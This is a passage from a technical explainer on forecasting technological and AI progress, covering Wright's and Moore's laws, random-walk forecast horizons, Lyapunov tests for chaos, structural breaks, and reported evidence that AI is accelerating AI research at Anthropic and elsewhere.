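Nagy and colleagues compared these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, using fixed trends. They dropped one law because it fitted past data well but forecast badly, and analysed 37,745 errors from the other five. Wright's law forecast most accurately, followed closely by Moore's law. The errors differed about ten times more between technologies than between laws.

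In their model, the square root of the absolute logarithmic error starts at about 0.17 and rises by about 0.025 a year. With base-10 logarithms, this means forecasts are typically off by a factor of roughly 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. These figures come from a set of technologies, most of which improved slowly.

The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows at a steady rate. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling lowers cost by 20%, cost falls by about 7% a year, and both laws fit. Their forecasts differ when production growth changes. If it speeds up, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall faster, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of this to distinguish the laws properly.

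Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of year-to-year changes. They gave Wright's law the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster has, and it still only slightly outperformed Moore's law. One reason is that cumulative production is much smoother than yearly production. By their approximation, if production grows at 10% a year, cumulative production is only about 22% as volatile as yearly production. It therefore rises almost steadily over time and adds little information beyond the date.

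For AI, this means a trend over time can forecast well even if the real cause of progress is growing investment. In that case, the forecasts would stay accurate only while investment grows at its usual pace.

### Turning the formula into a forecast horizon

If K is known and the shocks follow a bell curve, a forecast stays within a factor c of the outcome with probability at least p as long as

zK√(τ + τ²/m) ≤ ln c,

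where z is the number of standard errors that contains a share p of the outcomes, or 1.64 for 90%. Writing B for (ln c / zK)² and solving for τ gives the absolute horizon:

forecast horizon = (m/2) × [√(1 + 4B/m) − 1].

For DRAM, K is 0.38 a year. With ten past changes and a tolerance of a factor of 3 at 90%, B is 3.09 and the horizon is about 2.5 years. Correlated shocks with θ = 0.63 reduce the horizon to 1.9 years. A factor of 3 is a generous tolerance, because the forecast at 2.5 years is a threefold fall in price, with a 90% interval from almost no change to a ninefold fall.

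The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Horizon in years, independent shocks | Horizon in years, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM: K = 0.38, m = 10, factor of 3, 90% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| K = 0.24, as for transistors | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| K = 0.15, as for solar modules | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Five past changes | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 36 past changes | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Tolerance of a factor of 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Tolerance of a factor of 10 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
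| Probability of 50% | 9.4 | 6.5 |

The forecast horizon depends most on the volatility, K, and the error tolerance. When the horizon is short compared with m, it is roughly proportional to 1/K², so halving the volatility can almost quadruple it. At long horizons, error in the estimated drift dominates, and halving the volatility only about doubles the horizon. More history adds little for a volatile series like DRAM. Even with an unlimited record and independent shocks, its horizon would be only 3.1 years, because past data can't reduce the error from future shocks.

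These horizons are slightly too long because the forecaster doesn't know K. Using the Student t distribution reduces the DRAM horizon with independent shocks from 2.5 years to 2.1. With only five past changes, the horizon falls from 2.2 years to 1.4.

### Can old technologies calibrate AI forecasts?

The formula assumes future drift and volatility will match those of the past. Some of Farmer and Lafond's series changed slope, and the pooled errors reflect this, but a typical error across many technologies is a poor guide for a technology whose trend has just changed. For instance, *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of space launches, found signs of faster progress since about 2010. Its central forecast assumes the mass carried into orbit will keep growing at its average rate since then, while a more conservative scenario uses a 30-year average.

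Constant growth also can't continue forever. Many technologies spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) backtested S-curve forecasts on 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Their point forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when they looked decades ahead and started from only 5% of a technology's eventual spread. All 120 were mature technologies, though, and a forecaster doesn't know whether a young technology will ever mature. The method's 90% interval for the world's solar generation in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold range.

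Measurement noise is one of several features of AI data that also fit the model poorly. An error in a single reading of a task horizon makes one change look too large and the next too small. The error doesn't accumulate, but the formula treats it as a permanent shock. If the drift is known and the true shocks and measurement errors both have a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula gives twice the correct mean squared error at a lead of four periods. This would make the forecast horizon look shorter than it is.

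Another problem is that many AI trends follow the frontier, meaning the largest training run or the best result so far. A record can stay the same or rise, but it can't fall, so its changes can't follow a symmetrical bell curve. It is more likely to stay flat for long periods and then jump, and volatility estimated during a flat period will be too low.

AI indicators also move faster than almost anything in the old data. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies, halved about every ten months, while training compute for frontier language models has doubled about every five months. Extending Farmer and Lafond's fitted line that far would imply a volatility of about 1.2 a year, and forecasts would stay within a factor of 3 with 90% probability for well under a year. But the line was fitted mostly to chemicals, and there is no evidence in the data that it holds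 at such speeds, so it is better to estimate volatility from the AI series itself where possible.

Pooling could still help if researchers had enough comparable AI series. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of work on these models at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford, which now plans to study how AI's performance improves and how quickly AI spreads. Until these models are tested on such series, older technologies are better evidence for how forecast errors grow with the time horizon than for how large the errors will be in AI.

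## Lyapunov tests for chaos in short, noisy series

In the random-walk formula, errors grow because new shocks keep arriving, but forecasts can also fail in a system with no shocks. In a *chaotic* system, fixed rules determine each state from the one before, but they magnify small differences so fast that nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. This property is called *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*. Nobody can measure a starting point perfectly, so even someone who knows the rules can forecast only a limited time ahead.

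A simple example is the rule that the next value is 4x(1 − x), where x lies between 0 and 1. The rule stretches the distance between nearby values by a factor of about two per step on average, so a difference of 0.001 grows to about half the range in nine steps. But x never leaves the range, because the rule also folds it, so that 0.2 and 0.8 both lead to 0.64. Without folding, the states would keep moving apart, so chaos needs both stretching and folding, as Wolf, Swift and colleagues explain in *Determining Lyapunov Exponents from a Time Series* (1985).

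### The exponent and the predictability time

The *Lyapunov exponent*, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. A small initial error δ grows to about δ·exp(λτ) after a lead of τ. Setting this equal to the largest tolerable error, Δ, and solving for τ gives

predictability time = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

With λ = 1 per year, a 5% error grows to 50% in about 2.3 years. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely, to within 0.5%, extends this to about 4.6 years, and each further tenfold improvement adds only another 2.3 years.

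Wolf and colleagues give an example using Edward Lorenz's three-equation model of convection. The model's λ is 2.16 bits per second, which means the error doubles 2.16 times per second on average. If the starting point is accurate to one part in a million, or about 20 bits, the forecast is worthless after about nine seconds. Making the starting point a thousand times more accurate would add less than five seconds.

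Weather is the best practical case for this kind of calculation. Forecasters know the physical equations well enough to run a model many times from slightly different starting points and watch the runs separate. They can also check their forecasts every day. In the 1960s, Lorenz used exponents calculated over limited periods to study how predictability varied in a 28-variable model of the atmosphere. Ziehmann et al. (1999) note that several weather forecasting systems used related calculations to choose the starting points for their runs. If small errors double every two days, an error that starts at 1/32 of the tolerable size reaches that size in ten days, and halving the starting error adds two days.

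The formula gives a typical figure at best, because some states are much more predictable than others. *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* cautions against quoting 1/λ as the average predictability time. Suppose errors grow exponentially at a rate of 0.5 a year from half of all starting points and 1.5 a year from the other half. At the average rate of 1 a year, an error would grow tenfold in 2.3 years. The actual times are 4.6 years for the first half and 1.5 years for the second, an average of 3.1 years.

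### Estimating the exponent from a single series

To test AI progress for chaos, an analyst has to find times when the recorded series was in nearly the same state and compare what happened next, because nobody has reliable equations for AI progress or can rerun it from a slightly different state.

A single value rarely identifies a system's state. A pendulum at the bottom of its swing could be moving left or right, and its previous position shows which. *Delay embedding* therefore replaces each value with a list of that value and earlier ones, such as (yₜ, yₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₂). Floris Takens proved in 1981 that, with noise-free data and enough earlier values, such lists generally preserve the dynamics of the full system. A series of 30 observations yields 28 lists of three values.

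Wolf and colleagues' method takes one of these points, finds a close neighbour elsewhere in the series and follows both forward. When they have moved too far apart, it replaces the neighbour with a closer one in roughly the same direction and continues. It estimates λ as the average growth rate of the distance between the two points. Michael Rosenstein and colleagues published a simpler version in 1993. They pair every point with its nearest neighbour, average the logarithm of the distance within each pair, plot this average against the number of steps, and take λ from the slope of the straight part of the curve.

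Both methods can mistake random shocks for chaos. If two stretches of a random walk start 1% apart and receive independent shocks of 10% per period, they are typically 14% apart after one period, which looks like an exponent of about 2.6. The false exponent is larger when the stretches start closer together, and would be almost 5 if they started 0.1% apart.

In *Detecting nonlinearity and chaos in epidemic data*, Ellner, Gallant and Theiler avoid this by asking whether two nearby states would move apart if both received the same shocks. They fit a flexible equation that predicts each value from earlier ones, then use its derivatives to calculate how a small gap between the states would change. Under this definition, a random walk has λ = 0 because identical shocks leave the gap unchanged. A first-order autoregression with φ = 0.8 has λ = ln 0.8, or about −0.22 per step, because the gap shrinks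 by a fifth at each step.

George Sugihara and Robert May proposed a test in 1990 that uses forecast accuracy instead of distances. In a chaotic series, short-range forecasts can be good, but accuracy falls quickly as lead time grows. In a regular cycle with measurement errors, forecasts are about equally imperfect at every lead time. However, random shocks to the system itself also make distant forecasts worse, so Ellner and colleagues conclude that the test generally can't distinguish such shocks from chaos. For example, forecasts of the autoregression with φ = 0.8 lose almost all their skill within ten steps, even though the series isn't chaotic.

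### Surrogate data

Another approach is to check whether a series contains anything that a linear random process couldn't produce. In *The method of surrogate data*, Theiler et al. (1992) write that chaos is difficult to identify positively and that estimates of a system's dimension from limited, noisy data are "often, outright wrong". Their method compares the estimate from the original series with estimates from artificial series that share many of its properties.

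To make each artificial series, or *surrogate*, the analyst breaks the data into waves of different frequencies, keeps the size of each wave, shifts its timing at random and adds the waves back together. The surrogate keeps the original's linear correlations over time but loses any nonlinear structure. The analyst then calculates some measure of nonlinearity for the original and for, say, 19 surrogates. If the data came from a linear process, the original would have the most extreme value of the 20 only 5% of the time. The test still works if the measure is biased, because the same bias affects the surrogates.

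Ellner and colleagues applied this to epidemics after removing the seasonal pattern. Ten of twelve measles series were significantly nonlinear by at least one measure, compared with three of ten for mumps, rubella and chickenpox. They used eight measures, and if these were independent, a linear series would have about a one-in-three chance of appearing nonlinear by at least one. The result for the other diseases is therefore about what chance would produce, but the measles result is well above that.

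Nonlinear dynamics aren't necessarily chaotic, though. When Ellner and colleagues estimated Lyapunov exponents for these epidemics, they found stable dynamics, with many estimates at or just below zero. *Distinguishing between low dimensional dynamics* (1992) describes how random processes can also look like chaos in the older dimension tests.

### How much data the tests need

Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle gave a simple lower bound in 1992. To see how nearby states separate, an analyst needs each state to have at least one neighbour within some small distance r. If N states fill a region of width L and dimension D, about N(r/L)ᴰ of them will be that close to any given state. For this to be more than one,

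N > (L/r)ᴰ.

If "close" means within a tenth of the region's width, the analyst needs more than 10ᴰ observations, where D is the dimension, which can be a fraction because chaotic states often fill space only partly. Thirty observations are enough for a dimension of about 1.5, and 50 for 1.7. But chaos in a system that changes continuously requires a dimension above 2, so it takes more than 100 observations. Only systems that move in discrete steps, like the 4x(1 − x) rule, can be chaotic in fewer dimensions.

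Wolf and colleagues put the requirement at between 10ᴰ and 30ᴰ. Their own tests on noise-free data from known equations give a sense of what this means in practice:

| System | Dimension | Observations used | Error in the largest exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hénon map | 1.26 | 128 | within 5% |
| Rössler system | 2.01 | 1,024 | 5% |
| Rössler "hyperchaos" | 3.005 | 8,192 | within 10% |

Sampling more often doesn't make up for a short series. Wolf and colleagues estimate that even simple chaotic systems need 10 to 100 full cycles of data, because the analyst has to see the stretching in many different states. They also recommend at least 8 bits of precision, enough to distinguish 256 levels.

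Estimating only the sign of λ takes less data. Physics Today's *Ecology is more chaotic than previously thought* describes how a group of ecologists simulated populations with the short, error-filled records typical of fieldwork and tested which methods could still detect chaos. "We just wanted to get the sign right most of the time," said Stephan Munch, a member of the group. The best method, which fits equations to lagged values, missed 29% of the chaotic series and misclassified 4% of the non-chaotic series as chaotic. Rosenstein's method misclassified 66% of the non-chaotic series.

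The group then found chaos in about a third of 172 real population series, each with at least 30 observations. When they cut the chaotic series to 30 observations, 42% no longer tested as chaotic. A negative result from a series that short is therefore weak evidence against chaos, even when the method is good.

### Economic data and AI data

Economists have looked for chaos in output, employment, exchange rates and share prices since the 1980s. They have often found nonlinearity but rarely convincing evidence of chaos. William Brock and Chera Sayers found this in US business-cycle data in 1988. Annual data are especially difficult, and the review *Chaotic time series Part I* concludes that researchers in fields that rely on them need methods that require less data before they can establish chaos with any certainty.

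Later tests handle noise better. One by BenSaïda fits an equation to the series and then tests the estimated Lyapunov exponent, λ. *A Comprehensive Framework for Uncovering Non-Linearity and Chaos in Financial Markets* applied this approach to four stock indices because it performs well on noisy data. But *Controlled-Variable Selection based on Chaos Theory for the Tennessee Eastman Plant* (2021), a study of a simulated chemical plant, reports that the test's null hypothesis is that λ is zero or positive, which counts as chaos. A random walk has an exponent of exactly zero, so at a 5% significance level, a correctly calibrated version of the test would fail to reject "chaos" for 95% of random walks. Finding that an AI series is "consistent with chaos" on this test would therefore be almost uninformative.

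The *0–1 test* is another alternative that doesn't need delay embedding. It gives a number near 1 for chaos and near 0 for regular behaviour. Its developers acknowledge in *Testing for Chaos in Deterministic Systems with Noise* that the theory behind any numerical test for chaos assumes unlimited, noiseless data.

AI series fall far short of what these tests require. The quarterly data on chip performance per dollar have twelve observations, and most frontier series have a few dozen at best. They are also imprecise. If a series of task horizons has risen a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, METR's factor-of-2 uncertainty in both directions leaves about five distinguishable levels, or just over 2 bits. Removing the trend makes the problem worse, because the remaining fluctuations may be hardly larger than the measurement errors.

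With series this short and noisy, a positive test result would more likely come from noise or a poorly removed trend than from chaos, and a negative result would be only weak evidence for or against chaos.

### Why an exponential trend can look chaotic

The most serious mistake would be to run these tests on the raw level of a growing series. Suppose a task horizon doubles every seven months, and an analyst overestimates today's value of 5 hours by 5%, or a quarter of an hour. After a year, the true value is 16.4 hours and the error is 0.82 hours. After two years, they are 54 and 2.7 hours. The error in hours grows exponentially at the same rate as the series, so its apparent Lyapunov exponent is

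λ = ln 2 / (7/12) ≈ 1.2 per year.

The positive exponent here wrongly suggests a limit on predictability. With λ = 1.2, the predictability formula implies that a 5% error grows to 50% in less than two years, but the error stays at 5%. On a logarithmic scale, the two paths are parallel lines, so the gap between them is constant and λ is zero. A bank account with compound interest would produce the same false exponent.

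In a chaotic system, a smooth change of scale doesn't change λ. The states stay within a bounded region, so the new scale stretches or shrinks distances by only a limited factor, which doesn't affect the long-run growth rate of the gap between nearby states. If taking logarithms makes a positive exponent vanish, the exponent came from the trend.

The choice of scale also affects more familiar claims about AI progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the nearly straight line of the Epoch Capabilities Index with the steep curve of task horizons. If capability were proportional to the task horizon in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it, whereas on a logarithmic scale it is one more step in a long series.

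Taking logarithms removes the trend in the gap, but the series itself still has a trend. It makes more sense to test the growth rates for chaos, since they could plausibly stay within bounds. Chaos requires folding, and it is hard to say what would cause folding in the level of AI capability.

### When growth feeds on itself

There is one case in which small gaps do widen on a logarithmic scale, and it doesn't involve chaos. If better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the growth rate rises with the level already reached. With y as the natural logarithm of the level, a simple model of this is

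y′ = a·exp(by),

where y′ is the current growth rate and b is the strength of the feedback. When b is zero, growth is exponential at a constant rate. When b is 0.2, every doubling of the level raises the growth rate by about 15%. A negative b means that progress gets harder and growth slows.

Now take two paths separated by a small gap η. The gap changes at the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to y, multiplied by η:

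η′ = b·a·exp(by)·η = b·y′·η.

The gap therefore grows at b times the current growth rate. This rate is a *local* exponent because it changes as the series speeds up. Over any period, the gap grows by the same factor as the growth rate, so it doubles when the growth rate doubles.

The table starts with a doubling time of seven months, or a growth rate of 1.19 a year.

| b | Local exponent at the start, per year | Growth over two years | A 5% starting error after two years |
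|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11× | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 15× | 7% |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 25× | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 64× | 19% |

An error in b affects the forecast far more than an error in the starting level. If b is really 0.3 and the forecaster assumes zero, the two-year forecast is too low by a factor of six. Even when b is 0.3, a 5% error in the starting level changes the two-year forecast by only 19%.

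This kind of growth isn't chaotic, because the paths never fold back towards each other. They follow the same curve, one slightly ahead of the other. With a growth rate of 1.19, a 5% lead amounts to about 15 days, and in this model the lead stays at 15 days even as the gap in levels widens. The effect of the starting error therefore grows in forecasts of levels but not in forecasts of dates. The model can't hold indefinitely when b is positive. With b = 0.2, it predicts infinite growth after 4.2 years, so some limit would have to slow growth before then.

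For AI, the useful test is whether b exceeds zero. Taking logarithms of the model gives ln y′ = ln a + by, so b is the slope of the log growth rate against y. Measured growth rates can be zero or negative, so b is easier to estimate by regressing each change in y on the level before it and dividing the slope by the average growth rate.

This estimate is also imprecise when the series is short. Suppose the series doubles every seven months and its quarterly volatility is as large as its quarterly drift, roughly as in the chip data. Three years of quarterly changes would give b a standard error of about 0.28, so even the fastest case in the table would be hard to distinguish from zero. Six years would reduce the standard error to about 0.10. These are rough figures for a series that stays close to its trend and is measured without error. Measurement error would bias b downwards, because overestimating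 one level makes the next change look too small.

A positive estimate of b doesn't prove that AI capability speeds up its own growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributes it to reasoning models. If those models caused a one-time shift to a faster trend, b could be zero before and after the shift. Rising investment could also speed up progress without any feedback from AI capability.

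### Reading the cause from the error curve

Errors from different causes grow at different rates, so plotting past errors against lead time can help separate them. The table assumes a typical error of 0.10 in the natural logarithm, or about 10%, one year ahead.

| Cause of error | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shocks: grows with √τ | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Wrong drift: grows with τ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
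| Chaos, λ = 0.5 per year | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Chaos, λ = 1 per year | 0.10 | 0.27 | 2.0 |

When forecast error is plotted against time ahead on logarithmic axes, random shocks give a line with a slope of ½ and a wrong drift gives a slope of 1. Chaos gives a curve that steepens until the error approaches the full range of the system, where it flattens. *Nonlinear prediction as a way of distinguishing chaos from random fractal sequences* (Tsonis and Elsner, 1992) used the way errors scale with time to separate chaos from autocorrelated noise, which can produce a similar loss of forecast accuracy.

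Fast chaos in the log level would be easy to spot, since with λ = 1 the four-year error is five times as large as with a wrong drift. Slow chaos would be nearly impossible to detect, because distinguishing an error of 0.45 from one of 0.40 with reasonable confidence would require roughly 150 independent four-year forecasts, and twelve years of data contain only three that don't overlap.

In Farmer and Lafond's backtests on older technologies, errors grew roughly like those of a random walk for up to 20 years. A Lyapunov exponent of 0.5 a year in the log level would have multiplied errors by about 13,000 between the first year and the twentieth, so the backtests rule out sustained growth of that kind for those technologies. They can't rule out chaos in growth rates, because if growth rates were chaotic but bounded, their unpredictable ups and downs would add up much like random shocks, and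 errors in the level would still grow roughly with the square root of lead time. A forecaster who didn't know the underlying rules could use the random-walk formula whether growth rates were chaotic or random.

A slope above 1 isn't proof of chaos either. If the drift follows a random walk, errors grow as τ^1.5. A single lasting change in drift partway through the forecast period also makes errors grow faster than in proportion to lead. In a technology as young as AI, such a change is a more likely explanation than chaos.

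## Breaks in a trend

A *structural break* is a lasting change in how a series behaves. In *Forecasting with Breaks*, Clements and Hendry define it as a permanent change in a model's parameters. For an exponential trend, those parameters are the level, slope and volatility.

- In a level break, the series jumps once and then grows at its old rate. If a new training method suddenly doubles the longest task horizon, earlier forecasts for any date after the jump are too low by a factor of 2, whatever their lead.
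- In a slope break, the drift changes, and the error grows with time. A fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, for example, leaves a two-year forecast too low by a factor of 5.9.
- In a volatility break, the point forecast is still right on average, but the interval around it is wrong. If volatility doubles, a 90% interval based on the old value contains the outcome only about 59% of the time.

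Some breaks change both the level and the slope of a trend. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and also improved two to three times as fast as other models.

### Why breaks do more damage than noise

Forecasters build prediction intervals from past errors, so the intervals already allow for ordinary noise and for many faults in the model, which caused errors in the past too. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) explains that structural breaks, especially *location shifts*, cause forecast failure, and that a badly specified model rarely does so by itself. A location shift is a change in the average around which a series varies. For growth rates that average is the drift, so a break in a trend's slope is a location shift in its growth rate.

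Suppose a series has a volatility of 0.3 a year, and a forecaster estimates its drift from ten past changes. For a forecast two years ahead, the random-walk formula gives a typical error of 0.46 in the logarithm, or a factor of 1.6. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four just after the forecast, the break adds an error of 1.78, almost four times the typical error.

How long a break makes forecasts less accurate depends on the model. After a level break, new random-walk forecasts are accurate again straight away, while fixed-trend forecasts stay wrong until enough new data have moved the fitted line. After a slope break, both models continue to give too much weight to the old growth rate.

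### Testing for a break

The oldest standard test, which Gregory Chow published in 1960, requires the analyst to choose a possible break date in advance. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines before and after that date. If S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines, the test statistic is

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)],

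where n is the number of observations and k is the number of parameters in each line, here two. With 24 observations, S = 2.0 and S₁ + S₂ = 1.2, F is 6.7. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.5 only 5% of the time, so the analyst would conclude that there was a break.

This calculation assumes independent errors around the lines. A random walk can stay on one side of a fitted line for years, so the test often finds breaks in its level that aren't there. It is safer to test whether the average growth rate has changed.

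Another problem is that analysts usually choose the break date after looking at the data. If they try every date and keep the largest F statistic, they need a higher cutoff. For a change in average growth, searching all dates except those in the first and last 15% of the data raises the 5% cutoff in large samples from 3.8 to about 8.7.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, the analyst finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error while keeping every segment above a minimum length. The analyst adds another break only if it improves the fit by more than chance would explain.

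It can be hard to tell a break from gradual acceleration. Epoch AI compared eight curves on four capability metrics by fitting each curve to early data and checking its predictions of later data. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across the three metrics where progress had sped up, but several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on each metric. The fourth metric, from a machine learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break.

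In 2009, Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed a test that uses forecast errors instead of parameters. They say a *forecast breakdown* occurs when a model performs significantly worse on new data than on the data used to fit it. The analyst subtracts the average loss in the fitting period from the loss of each later forecast to get a "surprise loss", then tests whether the average surprise loss is above zero. For instance, if the mean squared error is 0.01 in the fitting period and 0.04 afterwards, the average surprise loss is 0.03.

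This average can hide a short failure. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (Casini, 2018) gives the example of a method that performs poorly from 2007 to 2012 but performs well before and after that period. Casini's alternative is to divide the forecasts into short blocks and find the largest change in average surprise loss between blocks. This is much better at detecting failures that are brief or come late in the sample. But each block must contain several forecasts, so the test probably needs more data than most AI series have.

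### Why forecasters recognise breaks late

A new slope is invisible until it has moved the series further than noise plausibly could. Suppose the drift of chip performance per dollar doubles from 0.085 a quarter, while its volatility stays at 0.096. After n quarters, the average of the new changes has a standard error of K/√n, so the increase is twice the standard error when

n = (2 × 0.096/0.085)² ≈ 5 quarters.

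By then, forecasts that extend the old trend are too low by a factor of about 1.5. The five-quarter estimate is optimistic because it assumes the analyst knows the old drift exactly. If the analyst estimated the drift from eleven quarterly changes, the wait is nearly ten quarters. Even then, the analyst has only about an even chance of detecting the change, because noise can hide part of the increase. If the old drift is known, a change half as large takes four times as long to detect.

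METR's first report mentioned a possible speed-up in the growth of task horizons from 2024. *METR Time Horizons* notes that this estimate rested on only six data points, and that later models confirmed it. A single new model is weak evidence of a break in the trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, but well within the confidence interval, and on the trend or slightly below it at an 80% success rate.

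### Short and long estimation windows

A forecaster who suspects a break can estimate the drift from recent data only. A longer window makes the estimate less noisy but slower to adapt, because it mixes old growth with new. The table gives the typical error in the estimated drift for the chip series, in hundredths of a log unit per quarter (roughly percentage points of growth).

| Window | No break | Drift doubled four quarters ago |
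|---|---|---|
| 2 quarters | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 quarters | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 5 quarters | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 8 quarters | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| 12 quarters | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Average of the 4- and 12-quarter estimates | 3.4 | 4.4 |

The best single window after the break is five quarters, even though it includes one quarter of growth from before the break, because the extra observation reduces noise more than it adds bias. Averaging the short-window and long-window estimates is slightly more accurate still and loses little accuracy if there was no break, so it is a sensible default for a forecaster who doesn't know whether the trend has changed.

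Long windows worked best for Farmer and Lafond's older technologies, but breaks may be more common in AI.

### How long a trend is likely to survive

Past breaks give a rough idea of how often to expect new ones. Suppose breaks arrive at random at a constant rate of r a year, however long ago the last one was. The chance of avoiding one for a very short time dt is 1 − r·dt. Multiplying these chances together over the whole lead gives

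probability of no break by lead τ = exp(−rτ).

An analyst might count two breaks in the seven years since 2019: the faster growth in task horizons from 2024 and a later speed-up at Anthropic. The break rate r is then 2/7, or 0.29 a year, which gives a trend a 56% chance of lasting two years without a break.

But two events are very weak evidence about the rate r. Its exact 95% interval runs from 0.035 to 1.03 breaks a year, a 30-fold range.

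| Lead | Survival at r = 0.035 | Survival at r = 0.29 | Survival at r = 1.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 75% | 36% |
| 2 years | 93% | 56% | 13% |
| 3 years | 90% | 42% | 5% |
| 5 years | 84% | 24% | 0.6% |

At the middle rate, the trend has an 80% chance of holding for about nine months. At the ends of the interval, that period is less than three months or more than six years. The single best estimate of the rate gives the trend a 56% chance of lasting two years. Averaging over the possible rates gives 47%, if all rates seemed equally likely before counting the breaks.

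The number of breaks is also uncertain, because analysts miss small ones and the two counted here come from different measures of capability. A forecast can still be useful if a break is small or comes late. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four halfway through a two-year forecast, the final error is a factor of 2.4, compared with 5.9 if it falls at the start.

### Could AI research speed itself up?

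A constant break rate is less plausible if AI is beginning to change the pace of its own development. The most detailed public evidence on this comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview staff. Over eleven weeks there, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

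METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Two years of progress at those rates would equal 2.6 to 6 years at the earlier pace.

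The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

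According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The conclusion therefore depends partly on METR's judgement of data that outsiders cannot examine.

The speed-up could have been a jump in level or a change in slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview, but that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted the chart with both a jump and a change in slope, which reduced the estimated increase in slope to 1.6 or 1.7 times. Using the smaller increase makes little difference to a forecast a few months ahead, but the difference grows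 for forecasts further ahead.

The cause of the speed-up matters more for long-range forecasts. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments, suggests a different cause. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. In that case, the new slope could last without getting steeper. The public data fit this explanation about as well as they fit METR's, and METR's evidence for a larger role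 for AI is mostly redacted.

If AI is the cause, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier growth and compute growth hasn't changed, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so she puts the necessary increase at perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff informally estimate about twelve.

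This argument also implies that a faster trend needs ever more help from AI to keep its new pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling without faster compute growth rules out the strongest claims that compute limits progress. But a shortage of compute for experiments could slow research later. AI assistance could therefore cause a lasting slope break, further acceleration or a temporary speed-up, and a year of data isn't enough to tell which is happening.

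The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The term here means AI helping researchers to design, train and debug its successors. His remark is weaker evidence than METR's measurements because it doesn't quantify the speed-up.

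Even a company with full access to its own data can be slow to recognise such a change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

### What could slow the trend

Growth can also slow down, as it did after OpenAI reported very fast growth in training compute in 2018. Rising costs are one possible cause of a slowdown. Frontier training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, so a run that costs $500 million now would cost about $21 billion in three years if the trend continued. If spending stopped growing and only hardware improved, training compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. A two-year forecast based on the old trend would then be about eleven times too high.

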